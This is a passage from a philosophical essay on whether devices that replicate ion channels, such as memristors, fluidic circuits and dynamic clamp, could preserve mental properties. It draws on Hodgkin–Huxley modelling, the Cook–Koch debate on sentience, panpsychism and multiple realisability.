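To fit a potassium channel to this definition, we separate the channel from its battery and let v be V − E_K. The current is then Gv, where the conductance G is g_K n⁴. The internal state is n, and the equation for dn/dt supplies f. The sodium channel fits in the same way, with two state variables, m and h, and a conductance of g_Na m³h. Hodgkin and Huxley had described both channels as resistors that change over time. *Hodgkin–Huxley Axon Is Made of Memristors* (Chua, Sbitnev and Kim, 2012) developed the theory of the whole axon as a circuit that contains memristors.

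In simulations, the channels also pass the usual test for a memristor. When the voltage across a memristor swings back and forth, its conductance differs between the rise and the fall, so a plot of current against voltage forms a loop. The current is zero whenever the voltage is zero, so the loop narrows to a point at the origin. Landsmeer and colleagues show such loops for both channels with a voltage that swings 50 mV in each direction, 200 times a second.

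Whether a channel counts as a memristor depends a little on the definition. Gonzalez-Raya and colleagues give a stricter one, which requires the internal state to stay constant when there is no voltage across the element. The potassium channel doesn't meet this requirement, because when V equals E_K, the voltage across the channel is zero but n still drifts towards about 0.16. Engineers call such an element volatile. Most published memristors are non-volatile because their makers want them to store data with the power off. Pershin and Di Ventra avoid the problem by calling the broader class "memristive systems" and reserving "memristor" for an ideal special case.

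### What the shared form shows

The memristor definition puts almost no limits on G and f, so very different things satisfy it. Pershin and Di Ventra's examples include thermistors, which are resistors whose resistance changes with temperature. Current warms a thermistor, so its temperature at any moment depends on earlier currents. A thermistor and a potassium channel therefore have equations of the same form, but no one would expect a neuron to work with thermistors in place of its potassium channels.

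The proof that ion channels are memristive is correct, but it does little to support the hardware argument. Premise 2 requires a device with the same G and f as the channel, at least approximately and over the voltages the neuron uses. Being a memristor means only that a device has some G and some f, which may differ from the channel's. Chua and his colleagues claimed that memristors are "the right stuff for building brains", and Landsmeer and colleagues respond that this leaves open which memristors are the right ones.

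Even a perfect match in G and f would only be a formal analogy in Hesse's sense. By itself, it would support conclusions about currents and voltages but not about M.

### Looking for a substitute

Landsmeer and colleagues turn the equations into a specification and compare existing devices with it. A substitute for either channel must respond to voltage, be volatile, and switch at about the right speed. It must also last, because the channels in a neuron that fires a few hundred times a second go through several billion cycles a year.

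The potassium channel is easier to imitate than the sodium channel. A suitable device conducts poorly at first, conducts better a few milliseconds after the voltage across it rises, and returns to its first state when the voltage falls. Many volatile memristors do roughly this. The sodium channel needs a more unusual device, because the voltage across it gets smaller in magnitude when the membrane voltage rises. If the sodium reversal potential, E_Na, is 50 mV, the voltage across the channel is −65 − 50 = −115 mV at rest and −70 mV when the membrane reaches −20 mV. The device must start conducting within a fraction of a millisecond after the voltage across it shrinks, then stop conducting even though the voltage has not returned to its resting value.

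The review concludes that no single physical device yet reproduces the original Hodgkin-Huxley equations faithfully. Suitable devices for potassium probably exist among those already published, but the review's search found none for sodium. This is fairly good news for the simplest version of the hardware argument, which concerns a potassium channel, but the lack of a sodium device is a serious gap for a brain made of such parts, at least if each channel must have its own single-device counterpart.

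Engineers can avoid that limit by using more components. Landsmeer and colleagues describe a breadboard circuit in which separate analogue modules compute the responses of the gates, and the circuit fires in many of the same patterns as neurons. Because its designers started from the equations, they could compare the circuit with them directly and put limits on the error. The circuit is larger and uses more energy, but size and energy use aren't part of the electrical role, so a large, wasteful circuit can satisfy premise 2 as well as a tiny one.

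Most physical memristor neurons instead use materials such as niobium dioxide or vanadium dioxide, which switch abruptly from insulator to conductor when a current heats them. One vanadium dioxide neuron produces bursts and other realistic firing patterns, and its designers projected that it would use no more energy per spike than the brain does. But its parts respond to current, while ion channels respond to voltage. Each memristor also has its own small capacitor, whereas different types of ion channel share the capacitance of one membrane. Landsmeer and colleagues conclude that such circuits may be good for brain-like computing but are not Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

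Ascoli, Demirkol and colleagues (2025) go further in the same direction in *Edge of Chaos Theory Unveils the First and Simplest Ever Reported Hodgkin–Huxley Neuristor*. Their simplest circuit consists of a niobium oxide memristor, a capacitor and a source of constant current. Two variables describe its state, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs four (V, n, m and h). Yet as the input current changes steadily, the circuit goes through the same three bifurcations as the model. These are points at which a system's behaviour changes in kind, as when a silent neuron begins to fire repeatedly.

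No element of this circuit corresponds one to one with the potassium channel, because the single memristor takes part in both the rise and the fall of the spike. Someone who agrees with Chalmers that the level of whole neurons is probably fine enough could still consider the circuit as a replacement for a neuron, although it would have to match the neuron's responses in much more detail than three bifurcations capture. The circuit has no bearing on premise 2 when the argument starts from an ion channel.

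### Voltage, speed and what carries the charge

Devices that spike like neurons may still work at quite different voltages. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas presented a silicon chip that responded to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper about brain-like hardware, reproduces their recordings. The two traces look alike partly because they are drawn at different scales, with the same length representing 100 mV for the neuron and 1 volt for the chip.

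For a system made entirely of such parts, the tenfold difference might not matter. If every voltage were ten times larger and every gate's response were scaled to match, the equations would have the same solutions on a larger scale. Someone who thinks that only functional organisation matters would have no reason to object to the larger voltages. A device that has to work among living channels must match their voltages more closely. In experiments by Olah and colleagues, shifting the simulated Kv3 channels by only 10 mV reduced firing. A one-volt device would need extra circuitry to convert its signals, and that circuitry would be part of whatever plays the channel's role.

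Speed raises the same issue. *Modeling of emergent memory and voltage spiking in ionic transport* (Robin, Kavokine and Bocquet, 2021) simulates a neuron built from two slits, each just wide enough for a single layer of water molecules. An electric field makes the dissolved ions in a slit gather into clusters. These form and dissolve slowly by molecular standards, so the slit's conductance depends on past voltages, and its equations have the memristor form. The simulated neuron fires about 10,000 times a second, while the fastest real neurons fire a few hundred times. The theory also predicts memory effects in realistic experiments at about 100 cycles per second and 0.1 volts, much closer to biology.

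Kamsma, Rossing and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced iontronic spiking modes with multiscale diffusive dynamics in a fluidic circuit*, modelled a fluid circuit whose spikes have voltages and frequencies typical of mammalian neurons. It contains four cone-shaped channels filled with salt water. When the voltage across a cone changes, salt builds up or runs low inside it, and its conductance changes with the amount of salt. Diffusion takes time, so the cone's memory lasts for roughly

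τ = L²/(12D)

where L is its length and D, the rate of diffusion, is 2 square micrometres per millisecond. A cone 1 micrometre long has a memory of 0.04 milliseconds, one of 15 micrometres has a memory of 9.4 milliseconds, and one of 90 micrometres has a memory of 338 milliseconds. The designer can therefore set the timing by choosing the length. With cones of all three lengths, the modelled circuit produces single spikes, regular spikes and repeated bursts, depending on very small differences in the input current.

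In this circuit, as in neurons but not in silicon chips, ions in water carry the charge. Kamsma and colleagues point out that solid-state devices typically rely on one kind of carrier, such as electrons, whereas neurons use several kinds of ions and molecules in parallel. But the circuit's cones have no protein gates, and the model uses ordinary batteries in place of concentration differences and gives all ions the same rate of diffusion. The modelled circuit works the same way whichever positive ion carries the current, whereas a potassium channel lets potassium through and keeps sodium out.

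| Device | Voltage | Timing | What carries the charge | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon neuron of 1991 | About ten times a neuron's | Same spiking pattern as a cortical neuron | Electrons | Built |
| Water slits (Robin and colleagues) | About 0.1 volts predicted for experiments | About 10,000 spikes a second in simulation | Ions in water | Theory and simulation |
| Fluid cones (Kamsma and colleagues) | Typical of mammalian neurons | Typical of mammalian neurons | Ions in water | Mathematical model |
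| Dynamic clamp | The living cell's own | 10,000 or more updates a second | Electrons in the electronics, ions in the electrode's fluid | In laboratory use |

The silicon neuron and the two fluid designs imitate a whole neuron. Experimenters can connect an electronic neuron to living ones, but that replaces a cell, not a channel. Dynamic clamp is the closest existing thing to a device that does a channel's job inside a living neuron.

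### How dynamic clamp does the job

The computer in a dynamic clamp has to track the state of the simulated channels to calculate how much current to inject. It updates that state every cycle, often 10,000 times a second or more, according to Pfeiffer, Barreda Tomás and colleagues (2022) in *A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance*.

At 10,000 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds. Suppose that the computer is simulating the squid's potassium channels, the voltage has just reached −20 mV, and the stored value of n is 0.318. At this voltage n should rise at (0.835 − 0.318)/2.31, or about 0.22 per millisecond, so the computer adds 0.022 and stores 0.340. The conductance is 36 × 0.340⁴, or about 0.48 mS/cm², and the current is 0.48 × 57, or about 27 µA/cm². Potassium current flows outwards, so the electrode draws positive charge out of the cell at that rate.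 This changes the cell's voltage, and the next cycle starts from the new value. In a protein channel n describes the positions of gates, and here it is a number in a computer's memory, but the resulting current is real in both cases.

The loop has to run fast enough to track the cell's currents. Pfeiffer and colleagues used it, unusually, to make a neuron behave as if its membrane had a different capacitance, and first tested the method on a simulated neuron. At 20,000 cycles a second, the method reproduced the firing rate well in one test, with 34.3 spikes a second instead of 34.9. But the spikes were too tall, at 55.0 mV instead of 45.7, because the loop couldn't fully track the fast sodium current. At 100,000 cycles a second, most such errors disappeared. Whether the slower loop was accurate enough depends on whether spike height matters or only firing rate, so anyone claiming functional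 equivalence has to specify which.

### Added channels in living neurons

Danielewicz and colleagues used dynamic clamp to simulate extra sodium and potassium channels in 17 granule cells, a type of neuron in the hippocampus, in slices of mouse brain. The potassium channels were in most cases a slow type called KM. In ten cells, they set the sodium conductance to 50 nanosiemens and the KM conductance to 50 or 20. The other cells needed different settings, with sodium conductances from 10 to 200 nanosiemens.

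Eight of the cells were slow, with a maximum rate below 12 spikes a second. The simulated channels raised these cells' average maximum from 7.5 to 36 spikes a second. Only one of the nine faster cells responded this way, and the change in the group's average was not statistically significant. With so few cells, that doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The experimenters adjusted the conductances for each cell until they saw an effect, so the size of the increase in the slow cells partly reflects the settings they chose.

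The device followed the same kind of equations in both groups, but it changed the firing of one group much more than the other's. So a component's contribution to a neuron depends on the rest of the neuron as well as on the component's own electrical role. We can expect two components with the same role to contribute the same thing only if they are in the same place in the same cell, which is how the contribution claim describes the device.

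The study also suggests that such a match may have limits. A neuron that receives too much excitation falls silent, a state known as depolarisation block. With the simulated channels, 44 per cent of the cells fell silent as the input current rose, began firing again at still higher currents, and then fell silent for good. Danielewicz and colleagues had not seen this before. They called it "flipping" and looked for an explanation in a mathematical model. When the model's sodium channel had three states, one of them closed, the neuron fired over a single range of currents. Adding a second closed state produced two such ranges with a silent gap between them.

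The two versions produced almost identical spikes. Someone who compared them only at moderate currents would have wrongly concluded that the two model sodium channels were functionally equivalent. The small difference between them had a large effect at strong currents, outside the usual range. The extra state may not fully explain that effect, since the voltages at which the channels opened and closed also differed by about 5 mV between the two versions.

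In all these cases, the device added channels to intact neurons rather than replacing existing ones. Olah and colleagues first blocked the real Kv3 channels, so the device came closer to taking over those channels' job. But the restored firing does not show that the device matches the blocked channels in detail, because quite different currents can have the same effect on firing.

In *Using dynamic clamp to quantify pathological changes in the excitability of primary somatosensory neurons*, Takkala and Prescott (2018) studied sensory neurons from rats, most of which respond to a steady current with a spike or two and then stop. In some chronic pain conditions, such neurons fire repeatedly instead. Takkala and Prescott produced the same switch by adding a simulated sodium conductance, whose parameters they found by searching for values that changed how the neuron starts its spikes. The conductance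 resembles a known sodium channel, NaV1.3, but they did not design it as a copy. Changes in many different real channels can cause the same switch. So if a device makes a neuron fire as it did before, this is evidence that the device does the right general kind of job, but we need to compare currents directly to know whether it plays the role of one particular channel.

### What the injected current leaves out

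Dynamic clamp also differs physically from the channels it imitates, as Danielewicz and colleagues acknowledge when they call their talk of "added" channels loose. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that the ions carrying current from the electrode may differ from those that pass through the cell's own channels, depending on the solution inside the electrode. In the granule-cell study, that solution contained a lot of potassium and very little sodium, so when the device imitated sodium channels, the positive charge entering the cell must have been mostly potassium. The voltage changed as it would have with sodium, but the cell did not receive the sodium.

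This may make little difference to a spike, since the current-balance equation contains only total currents, but it matters more for calcium channels. Calcium carries charge into the cell and also acts there as a chemical signal, for example by triggering transmitter release at synapses. A clamp that imitates a calcium channel can supply the charge, but it can't supply the signal unless the electrode contains calcium.

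A neuron's channels are also spread over its cell body and branches, where the voltage can differ from one part to another, while the electrode measures voltage and injects current at one point. Pfeiffer and colleagues expected their artificial change in capacitance to affect only the part of the cell near the electrode, and they chose granule cells partly because these cells are electrically compact. In a neuron with long branches, a single electrode in the cell body can't reproduce what channels far out on a branch do to signals arriving there.

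## Whether an ion channel has a mental property to pass on

A device can inherit a mental property from an ion channel only if the channel has one. Hardly anyone claims outright that it does. The closest thing to a published case is an open letter to the neuroscientist Christof Koch, which Scientific American printed with his reply. In it, Norman Cook, Antonio Damasio, Gil Carvalho, Harry Hunt and Oliver Sacks propose that sentience, the capacity to feel, begins when positive ions rush into a cell.

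### The inrush of positive ions

Cook and his co-signatories doubt that a membrane, a metabolism or ways of keeping an internal state steady could alone explain why some organisms have minds, because every living cell has all three. Excitability, the ability to sense a stimulus and respond within several milliseconds, sets certain cells apart. Single-celled protozoa and the sensory receptors, neurons and muscle cells of animals all do this by opening pores that let ions through. The signatories argue that if the same mechanism is at work in protozoa and in people, the simplest view is that the sudden entry of positive ions is the key to a cell's awareness of its surroundings. An animal's awareness would come from billions of such cells acting together, synchronised in some way that nobody has yet worked out.

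They also suggest that such awareness would be useful as an alarm, because a sudden inrush of positive charge could mean that outside fluid was entering the cell through a torn membrane.

Parsimony supports this argument less than it seems to. It favours a single cause for a shared effect, but the effect that protozoa and neurons clearly share is a fast response. Whether protozoa are also sentient is the point in dispute. Muscle cells use the same mechanism, and few people think a muscle feels anything. The signatories also concede that plants produce action potentials. They reply that animal neurons are unusual in how quickly they recruit other excitable cells, but that concerns how neurons are connected, so it shifts part of the explanation from the ion flow to the network.

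Excitability is also very common. Meech and Mackie, in *Evolution of Excitability in Lower Metazoans*, attribute it to all forms of life. *Spark or Sound*, a paper on the physics of nerve signals, defines it in a way that also covers many non-living systems. By this definition, an excitable system has a stable resting state and damps small disturbances, but a disturbance above some threshold produces a large swing, after which the system typically does not respond to further stimulation for a while. An electronic circuit can meet this definition. Anyone who equated sentience with this kind of excitability would therefore have to call such a circuit sentient, without needing to compare it with an ion channel.

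The signatories avoid this result by defining excitability as the inrush of positive ions itself. They also distinguish their question from "information processing" approaches that silicon might implement. So anyone who uses their letter to defend premise 1 is relying on people who would probably reject premise 3.

A potassium channel is an awkward example for them in any case, because it lets positive ions out. On their view, this helps end the event that matters and restore the cell's balance.

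### Thick and thin fibres

The letter's signatories, citing the ion-channel expert Bertil Hille, doubt that the inrush of ions has much perceptual significance in the squid's giant axon. That axon is so wide that a spike makes a change of only about 1 part in 100,000, compared with about 10 per cent in the small axons and dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals) of most nervous systems. The letter calls the squid figure a change in the voltage gradient, but it makes sense only as a change in ion content, since a spike changes the voltage across the squid's membrane by about 100 mV, much as in other neurons.

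The difference comes from geometry. The charge needed for a given voltage change grows with the area of the membrane, while the amount of fluid inside grows with the volume of the fibre. For a cylinder of diameter d, the smallest rise in sodium concentration that can change the voltage by ΔV is

4CΔV/(Fd)

where C is the membrane's capacitance per unit area and F is the charge on one mole of sodium ions, 96,485 coulombs. If C is 1 microfarad per square centimetre and ΔV is 100 mV, typical sodium concentrations give these results:

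| Fibre | Diameter | Sodium already inside | Minimum rise | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon | 500 micrometres | 50 millimolar | 0.00008 millimolar | about 1 part in 600,000 |
| Very thin mammalian fibre | 0.1 micrometres | 10 millimolar | 0.41 millimolar | about 4 per cent |

In a real spike, potassium leaves while sodium is still entering, so more sodium enters than this minimum. That brings both results closer to the figures in the letter.

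Both fibres go through the same voltage change. If spikes matter for awareness only in the thin one, then the relevant factor is the change in the cell's contents, which depends on the fibre's width as well as its channels. The squid axon is also the cell for which Hodgkin and Huxley wrote their equations. So on the signatories' view, a channel can play its full electrical role with almost no perceptual significance, which counts against premise 3. A dynamic clamp could reproduce the thin fibre's voltage without reproducing the change in sodium.

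The signatories offer no experiment that connects the size of the change to awareness, and they say that the quantitative details need more study.

### Koch's replies

Koch agrees that nobody would be conscious without the inflow of positive ions, but he points out that people also need a beating heart and oxygenated blood to be conscious. He calls all of these background conditions, which make consciousness possible without being enough for it. The comparison slightly understates the role of ion channels. What a person sees depends in detail on which neurons fire and when, and channels shape that firing, whereas a mechanical pump can replace the heart without changing what the person sees. Still, Koch is right that being necessary for consciousness is no evidence of being conscious.

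Koch then considers grand mal seizures, in which neurons across the cortex fire together, huge numbers of positive ions flow in, and the patient quickly loses consciousness. He concludes that the pattern of the inflow across time and across neurons must matter. The signatories had not claimed that more inflow always means more consciousness, but they had said that cells must synchronise, and a seizure is an extreme case of synchrony. So they need to say which kind of synchrony produces awareness and which kind destroys it. They could reply that each cell remains sentient during the seizure although the person does not, but it is hard to see what could confirm or refute this. The example does not undermine the contribution claim, because a device that plays the channel's role passes its current at the right times and so preserves the pattern.

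Koch's point about the cerebellum is a stronger objection. This structure at the back of the brain holds four out of five of the brain's neurons, and they fire at high rates. Yet losing it has no measurable effect on whether a person is conscious or what they are conscious of. The signatories can't answer this objection by comparing thick and thin fibres, because the cerebellum contains vast numbers of axons only a few tenths of a micrometre across. By the calculation above, each spike should change the sodium content of these axons by a percent or more.

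The cerebellum also complicates the weaker form of premise 1, that the channel contributes to M. A potassium channel in the visual cortex may contribute to seeing red while a channel of the same type in the cerebellum contributes nothing, so anyone who asserts the premise has to specify where the channel is.

### The antimatter brain

In his most unusual reply, Koch imagines a universe that began slightly differently and was dominated by antimatter, which is like ordinary matter with the charges reversed. In that universe, negatively charged sodium would flow into cells, and the mechanisms of excitability would be the same. So the ions' positive charge can't be what matters. Koch thinks the overall causal effect of their flow on the system matters instead.

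Like the hardware argument, this is an argument from sameness of role. Something different does the ions' job, and Koch assumes that consciousness would be unaffected. But the antimatter ion differs from the ordinary one only in the sign of its charges. It has the same mass and size, and as far as physicists can tell, it would react with other antimatter just as sodium reacts with matter. A pore made of antimatter would change shape and select ions in the same way. The example doesn't help decide whether any of these other features matter, because the antimatter brain has all of them, while a microcontroller matches little besides the channel's current.

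The swap also has to be total, because an antimatter channel in an ordinary membrane would annihilate with the atoms around it. So the example supports something like the whole-system claim, but only for an exact mirror image of a brain. It can't serve as a model for replacing parts one at a time.

Most people will agree that the antimatter creature is conscious, because nothing that might plausibly matter has changed. An engineer can't give the same reassurance about an electronic device. The signatories could also accept the example without giving up much, by saying that what matters is a sudden inflow of charge, positive or negative, that upsets the cell's resting balance.

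Koch's conclusion would apply to an electronic device if it had the same "overall causal effect" on the system as the ion flow. Matching a calcium channel's current would not be enough, because the channel's overall effect includes chemical signals. Koch is also a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, so he can accept that the antimatter brain would be conscious, because it has the same cause-and-effect structure as an ordinary brain, and deny that a computer simulating it would be.

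### Parts and wholes

Koch calls consciousness a system-level property and compares studying ion channels to studying transistors. Knowing how electrons on a transistor's gate control the current through it does not explain why people can reach the internet from almost anywhere, or how a search finds an obscure essay in an instant. These depend on how billions of computers are connected and how search engines index what is on them. Similarly, *On Having No Head*, a paper on cognition outside the brain, attributes neurons' computing power to the dynamics of networks and not to any unique property of the cells.

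The comparison with the internet works against the inheritance claim, since no transistor is accessible from anywhere or retrieves essays. But it doesn't show that the physics of the parts is irrelevant. The internet would be just as useful if engineers built it from other components, because its usefulness is a matter of function. Anyone making the hardware argument needs to show that consciousness is also a matter of function.

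Reasoning that a part must have a property because the whole has it is the fallacy of division. The fallacy of composition is the reverse, reasoning that the whole must have a property because its parts do. The tuning circuit in a simple radio illustrates both. It consists of a coil and a capacitor connected in a loop, and it responds most strongly at the frequency

1/(2π√(LC))

where L is now the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. With a coil of 100 microhenries and a capacitor of 250 picofarads, this is about 1.007 megahertz, in the AM band. It would be a fallacy of division to conclude that the capacitor is tuned to 1.007 megahertz. It would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that the circuit isn't tuned to anything because neither of its parts is.

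Suppose someone replaces the radio's 250-picofarad mica capacitor with a ceramic one of the same capacitance. The radio stays on the same station. The ceramic capacitor contributes exactly what the mica one did to the tuning, but the mica capacitor had no tuning of its own to pass on. With a 260-picofarad capacitor, the circuit would respond best at about 0.987 megahertz, two stations away where AM stations are spaced 10 kilohertz apart.

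Some properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. The circuit's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, so a heavier capacitor makes a heavier circuit. There is no general rule about which properties behave like mass and which like tuning, so people have to find out case by case. The inheritance claim holds only if consciousness behaves at least somewhat like mass.

### Necessary, contributing, conscious

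Studies of brain damage show that being necessary for a mental state, contributing to one and being conscious are different properties of a brain part. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) discusses the insula, a region of the cortex that maps the state of the body. A patient who lost the insula on both sides to encephalitis still felt pain, pleasure, hunger and sadness, which counts against some researchers' proposal that the insula is the only basis of human feelings. But brain-imaging studies consistently find it active when people have feelings, and damage on one side makes people worse at telling temperatures and painful stimuli apart. People can therefore have feelings without the insula, but it probably contributes by making them more precise.

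By contrast, damage to the rear half of the upper brainstem is associated with coma or a vegetative state, while damage to the front half leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. Something in the rear half therefore seems to be necessary for consciousness. That does not imply that the rear half is itself conscious, just as the heart being necessary for consciousness does not imply that the heart is conscious.

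A single potassium channel contributes a little to a neuron's firing but is not necessary for it, and the lesion evidence gives no reason to think the channel is conscious.

The same evidence limits what Koch can conclude from the cerebellum. The insula case shows that people can survive losing a region that normally contributes to their feelings. Koch's claim about the cerebellum is stronger because he says its loss doesn't measurably change the content of consciousness either, but the cerebellum could still make a contribution too small to measure.

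### Whether single cells feel anything

Even if no channel is sentient, a neuron might be. Damasio and Carvalho looked for the origins of feeling in the nerve fibres that carry signals about the body's internal state. Most of these fibres lack myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals and seals the membrane off from its surroundings. About 80 per cent of the fibres in the main trunk of the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brainstem, have none. Damasio and Carvalho suggest that these fibres stayed bare during evolution because feeling depends on contact between the membrane and its surroundings. The evidence is indirect, and they mention another explanation, that very thin fibres would benefit too little from a sheath to justify the resources it needs.

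They describe sentience as a "proto-phenomenon" in cells, which becomes a feeling when many cells synchronise. In their model, a slight drop in oxygen affects few fibres and produces little or no response, while a severe drop affects many and the person consciously feels it. So ions can flow in one of these fibres without the person feeling anything. A USC Dornsife programme page, which lists Damasio and Carvalho among its investigators, also places the neural basis of feelings at every level from single neurons to the cortex. This means that neurons contribute to feeling, but it doesn't require any individual neuron to feel.

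Damasio has more recently distinguished sharply between sensing and sentience. *Sensing is a far cry from sentience* (Damasio and Damasio, 2023) argues that plants can detect things and respond appropriately without feeling or experiencing anything. *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking* (Damasio and Damasio) extends the point to single-celled organisms because they lack a nervous system. Damasio repeats it in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), where he also allows that a robot with a sufficiently vulnerable body could develop a kind of consciousness unlike ours. Either he has changed his mind since the open letter, or he used "sentience" there to mean something weaker than feeling. In either case, the letter gives little support to the idea that a cell has experiences, and less to the idea that a channel does.

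*Animal sentience* discusses the paramecium, a single-celled organism that seems to react to pain. When it meets acetic acid or a very salty solution, it backs away and swims in another direction, or fires tiny defensive structures called trichocysts. Most people don't infer that it feels pain, and its lack of a nervous system seems to undercut that inference. But scientists who credit fish with pain have to explain why lacking a nervous system undercuts the inference when lacking a neocortex does not. *Animal sentience* calls for a theory of defeaters, the facts that undercut such inferences, to settle these cases. The case for an ion channel having a mental property is weaker than the case for a paramecium feeling pain, because an ion channel doesn't behave in these ways.

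Some biologists hold that every cell is conscious. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, propose that receptors, ion channels and pumps in the membrane together generate a field that gives the cell a simple awareness. They list channels among the structures that support the cell's consciousness, but they attribute that consciousness to the cell. To infer from this that a channel is conscious would be another fallacy of division.

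*Neurobiological emergentism*, which holds that single cells sense without being sentient, describes one of Reber's main arguments. He thinks consciousness could not have arisen naturally somewhere between bacteria and sentient animals, so bacteria must already have had it. But if consciousness could not appear gradually as nervous systems evolved, it is also unclear how it could have appeared when lifeless molecules first formed a cell. Someone who finds the argument convincing therefore has a reason to ascribe experience to the molecules too.

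### If all matter has experience

Panpsychists take that further step by holding that consciousness is a fundamental feature of all matter, so even electrons may have some extremely simple form of it. In *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Goff argues that physics describes only what matter does. Physicists characterise mass, for example, by how massive things attract one another and resist acceleration, which leaves open what matter is in itself. But if the mind is not separate from the physical world, we know from introspection that the matter in brains involves experience. Goff thinks this is all we know about the inner nature of matter, and that it is simplest to suppose the rest of matter is similar.

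Brains make up a tiny and unusual part of the universe, so inferring from them that matter elsewhere has mental properties is like inferring from one car with a box of tissues that every car on the freeway has one. Goff would say that he relies on simplicity, not sample size, but it is unclear how strongly simplicity supports the conclusion.

Other critics deny that matter has any inner nature beyond what it does. Goff replies that this view is circular. On this view, mass is what curves spacetime, and the curvature of spacetime is what affects massive objects in certain ways, so the definitions don't help someone who understands neither term. His critics answer that we have to understand such things together.

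Even if the critics are right that an ion channel is nothing more than what it does, a hardware device with the same electrical role need not be the same kind of thing. An ion channel binds potassium, changes shape and reacts with other molecules, and its electrical role is only a small part of all this.

If Goff is right, the ion channel and the device both contain simple experience. The device's role doesn't explain this, because the device would contain simple experience even when unplugged, and so would a brick. In the formula P(M) = fc + (1 − fc)s, s is the chance that M is present for some reason other than the role. If M is having some kind of experience, a convinced panpsychist will set s to 1, which makes P(M) equal 1 however inaccurate the device is. If M is feeling pain, panpsychism alone gives no reason to raise s.

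Panpsychists also need to explain how tiny experiences make up a person's experience, which philosophers call the combination problem. In 1890 the psychologist William James illustrated it with a twelve-word sentence. If twelve people are each given one word and think about it as hard as they like, none of them will be conscious of the whole sentence, even if they stand close together.

The answer matters for the contribution claim. If experiences combine because of how a system's parts affect one another, a device that preserves those effects might leave a person's experience unchanged. But the device might change the experience if experiences combine through a physical relation that a pore has with its surroundings and a circuit lacks. The philosophers Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley, for instance, think that under panpsychism it matters whether a machine is digital.

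Anyone who starts from conscious cells faces a version of the problem. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* asks whether single human neurons are sentient and, if not, at what point they become part of something that is. Baluška and colleagues suggest that the information fields of individual cells overlap to form a larger one, which they call an N-space episenome, and that this allows a shared consciousness. They argue that cells can't coordinate their behaviour without a shared way of measuring stresses. But cells could share information and coordinate without sharing an experience, just as James's twelve people could read out their words in order.

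*Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness* avoids the problem by denying that neurons' experiences combine. It proposes that each neuron in a brain has its own mind. Most of these minds are simple, but many neurons at the sides of the prefrontal cortex each have the rich kind of experience that people usually attribute to the whole brain. On this theory, replacing a potassium channel in one of those neurons could directly affect only that neuron's mind. Many others would go on having much the same experience, so the person's reports might not reveal the change.

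## What multiple realisability does and does not show

An ion channel may contribute to a mental property even if it has none itself, and a device might make the same contribution. People who hold this view often appeal to multiple realisability. They reason that if pain doesn't require any particular material, replacing protein with silicon should make no difference to it.

### Octopuses and money

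Hilary Putnam made multiple realisability famous in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). He was arguing against identity theorists, who held that pain is identical to a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. If they were right, every creature that can feel pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, would have to be capable of that state, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals independently evolved very similar eyes. But identity theory needs a common physical state for every mental state that different species share. The theory would fail if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one does.

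Jerry Fodor argued more broadly in *Special Sciences* (1974) that psychology can have its own kinds and laws, even if nothing in physics corresponds to them. His example was economics. According to Gresham's law, if two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less precious metal in it and hoard the other. Laws about money cover payments in wampum, banknotes and cheques. A physical description of all these payments would be a long list of unlike events, which no physicist would treat as a single kind, but economists can still discover laws about them.

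Money is an easy case because it is defined by its role, so anything that people generally accept as payment is money. Putnam's argument can't rely on such a definition. It depends on the judgement that octopuses really do feel pain or hunger, and on the expectation that their brains realise these states differently from ours.

### From "could be" to "is"

If these arguments succeed, they support the hardware argument by showing that a difference in material does not by itself rule out the same mental state. Someone who says a device couldn't contribute to pain because it isn't made of protein then needs to explain what the protein does that matters. In the earlier formula, c was our credence that playing the role is sufficient for M. Multiple realisability removes one reason for setting c at zero, but it doesn't determine how high c should be.

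Multiple realisability also does not show that any particular device realises M. Locksmiths can make a key for the same door out of brass, steel or hard plastic, but you would need to know that a particular steel key has the right shape before concluding that it will open the door.

Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin distinguish multiple realisability from substrate-independence in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*. A function is multiply realisable if it can be implemented in many ways, and substrate-independent if it doesn't depend on any specific structure, material or medium. The hardware argument requires something close to substrate-independence, at least for the materials that engineers use, but octopuses are evidence only for multiple realisability. An octopus brain is laid out differently from a human one, but it also consists of living cells with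 protein channels.

Whether M is substrate-independent depends on what sort of property it is. Campero and colleagues note that computational organisation is abstract, so it implies some degree of multiple realisability. They also note that physical systems have causal and structural properties that are not multiply realisable in this way. If M depends on one of those properties, two systems could have the same computational organisation and differ in M.

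Putnam's own account also fits the hardware argument badly, because it ascribes pain to whole organisms. To avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain, he added the condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for pain. On his account, no part of a creature that feels pain, whether ion channel or device, could have that organisation itself. His account therefore does not support the inheritance claim, and supports at most the contribution claim and the whole-system claim.

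### Jade

Jaegwon Kim argued in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) that multiple realisability makes it harder to generalise about the mind. His example was jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose you measure a hundred pieces of jade, find that each is about 3.3 times as dense as water, and predict the same for the next piece. If the hundred pieces were all jadeite, your measurements support a generalisation only about jadeite, and your prediction will be wrong if the next piece is nephrite, which is only about 3 times as dense as water.

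Kim thought that a particular pain has only the causal powers of the physical state that realises it, so pains with different realisers may do different things. He concluded that if pain's realisers were as varied as Putnam supposed, studies of human pain would tell us only about human pain, and we would need separate studies for octopuses and machines.

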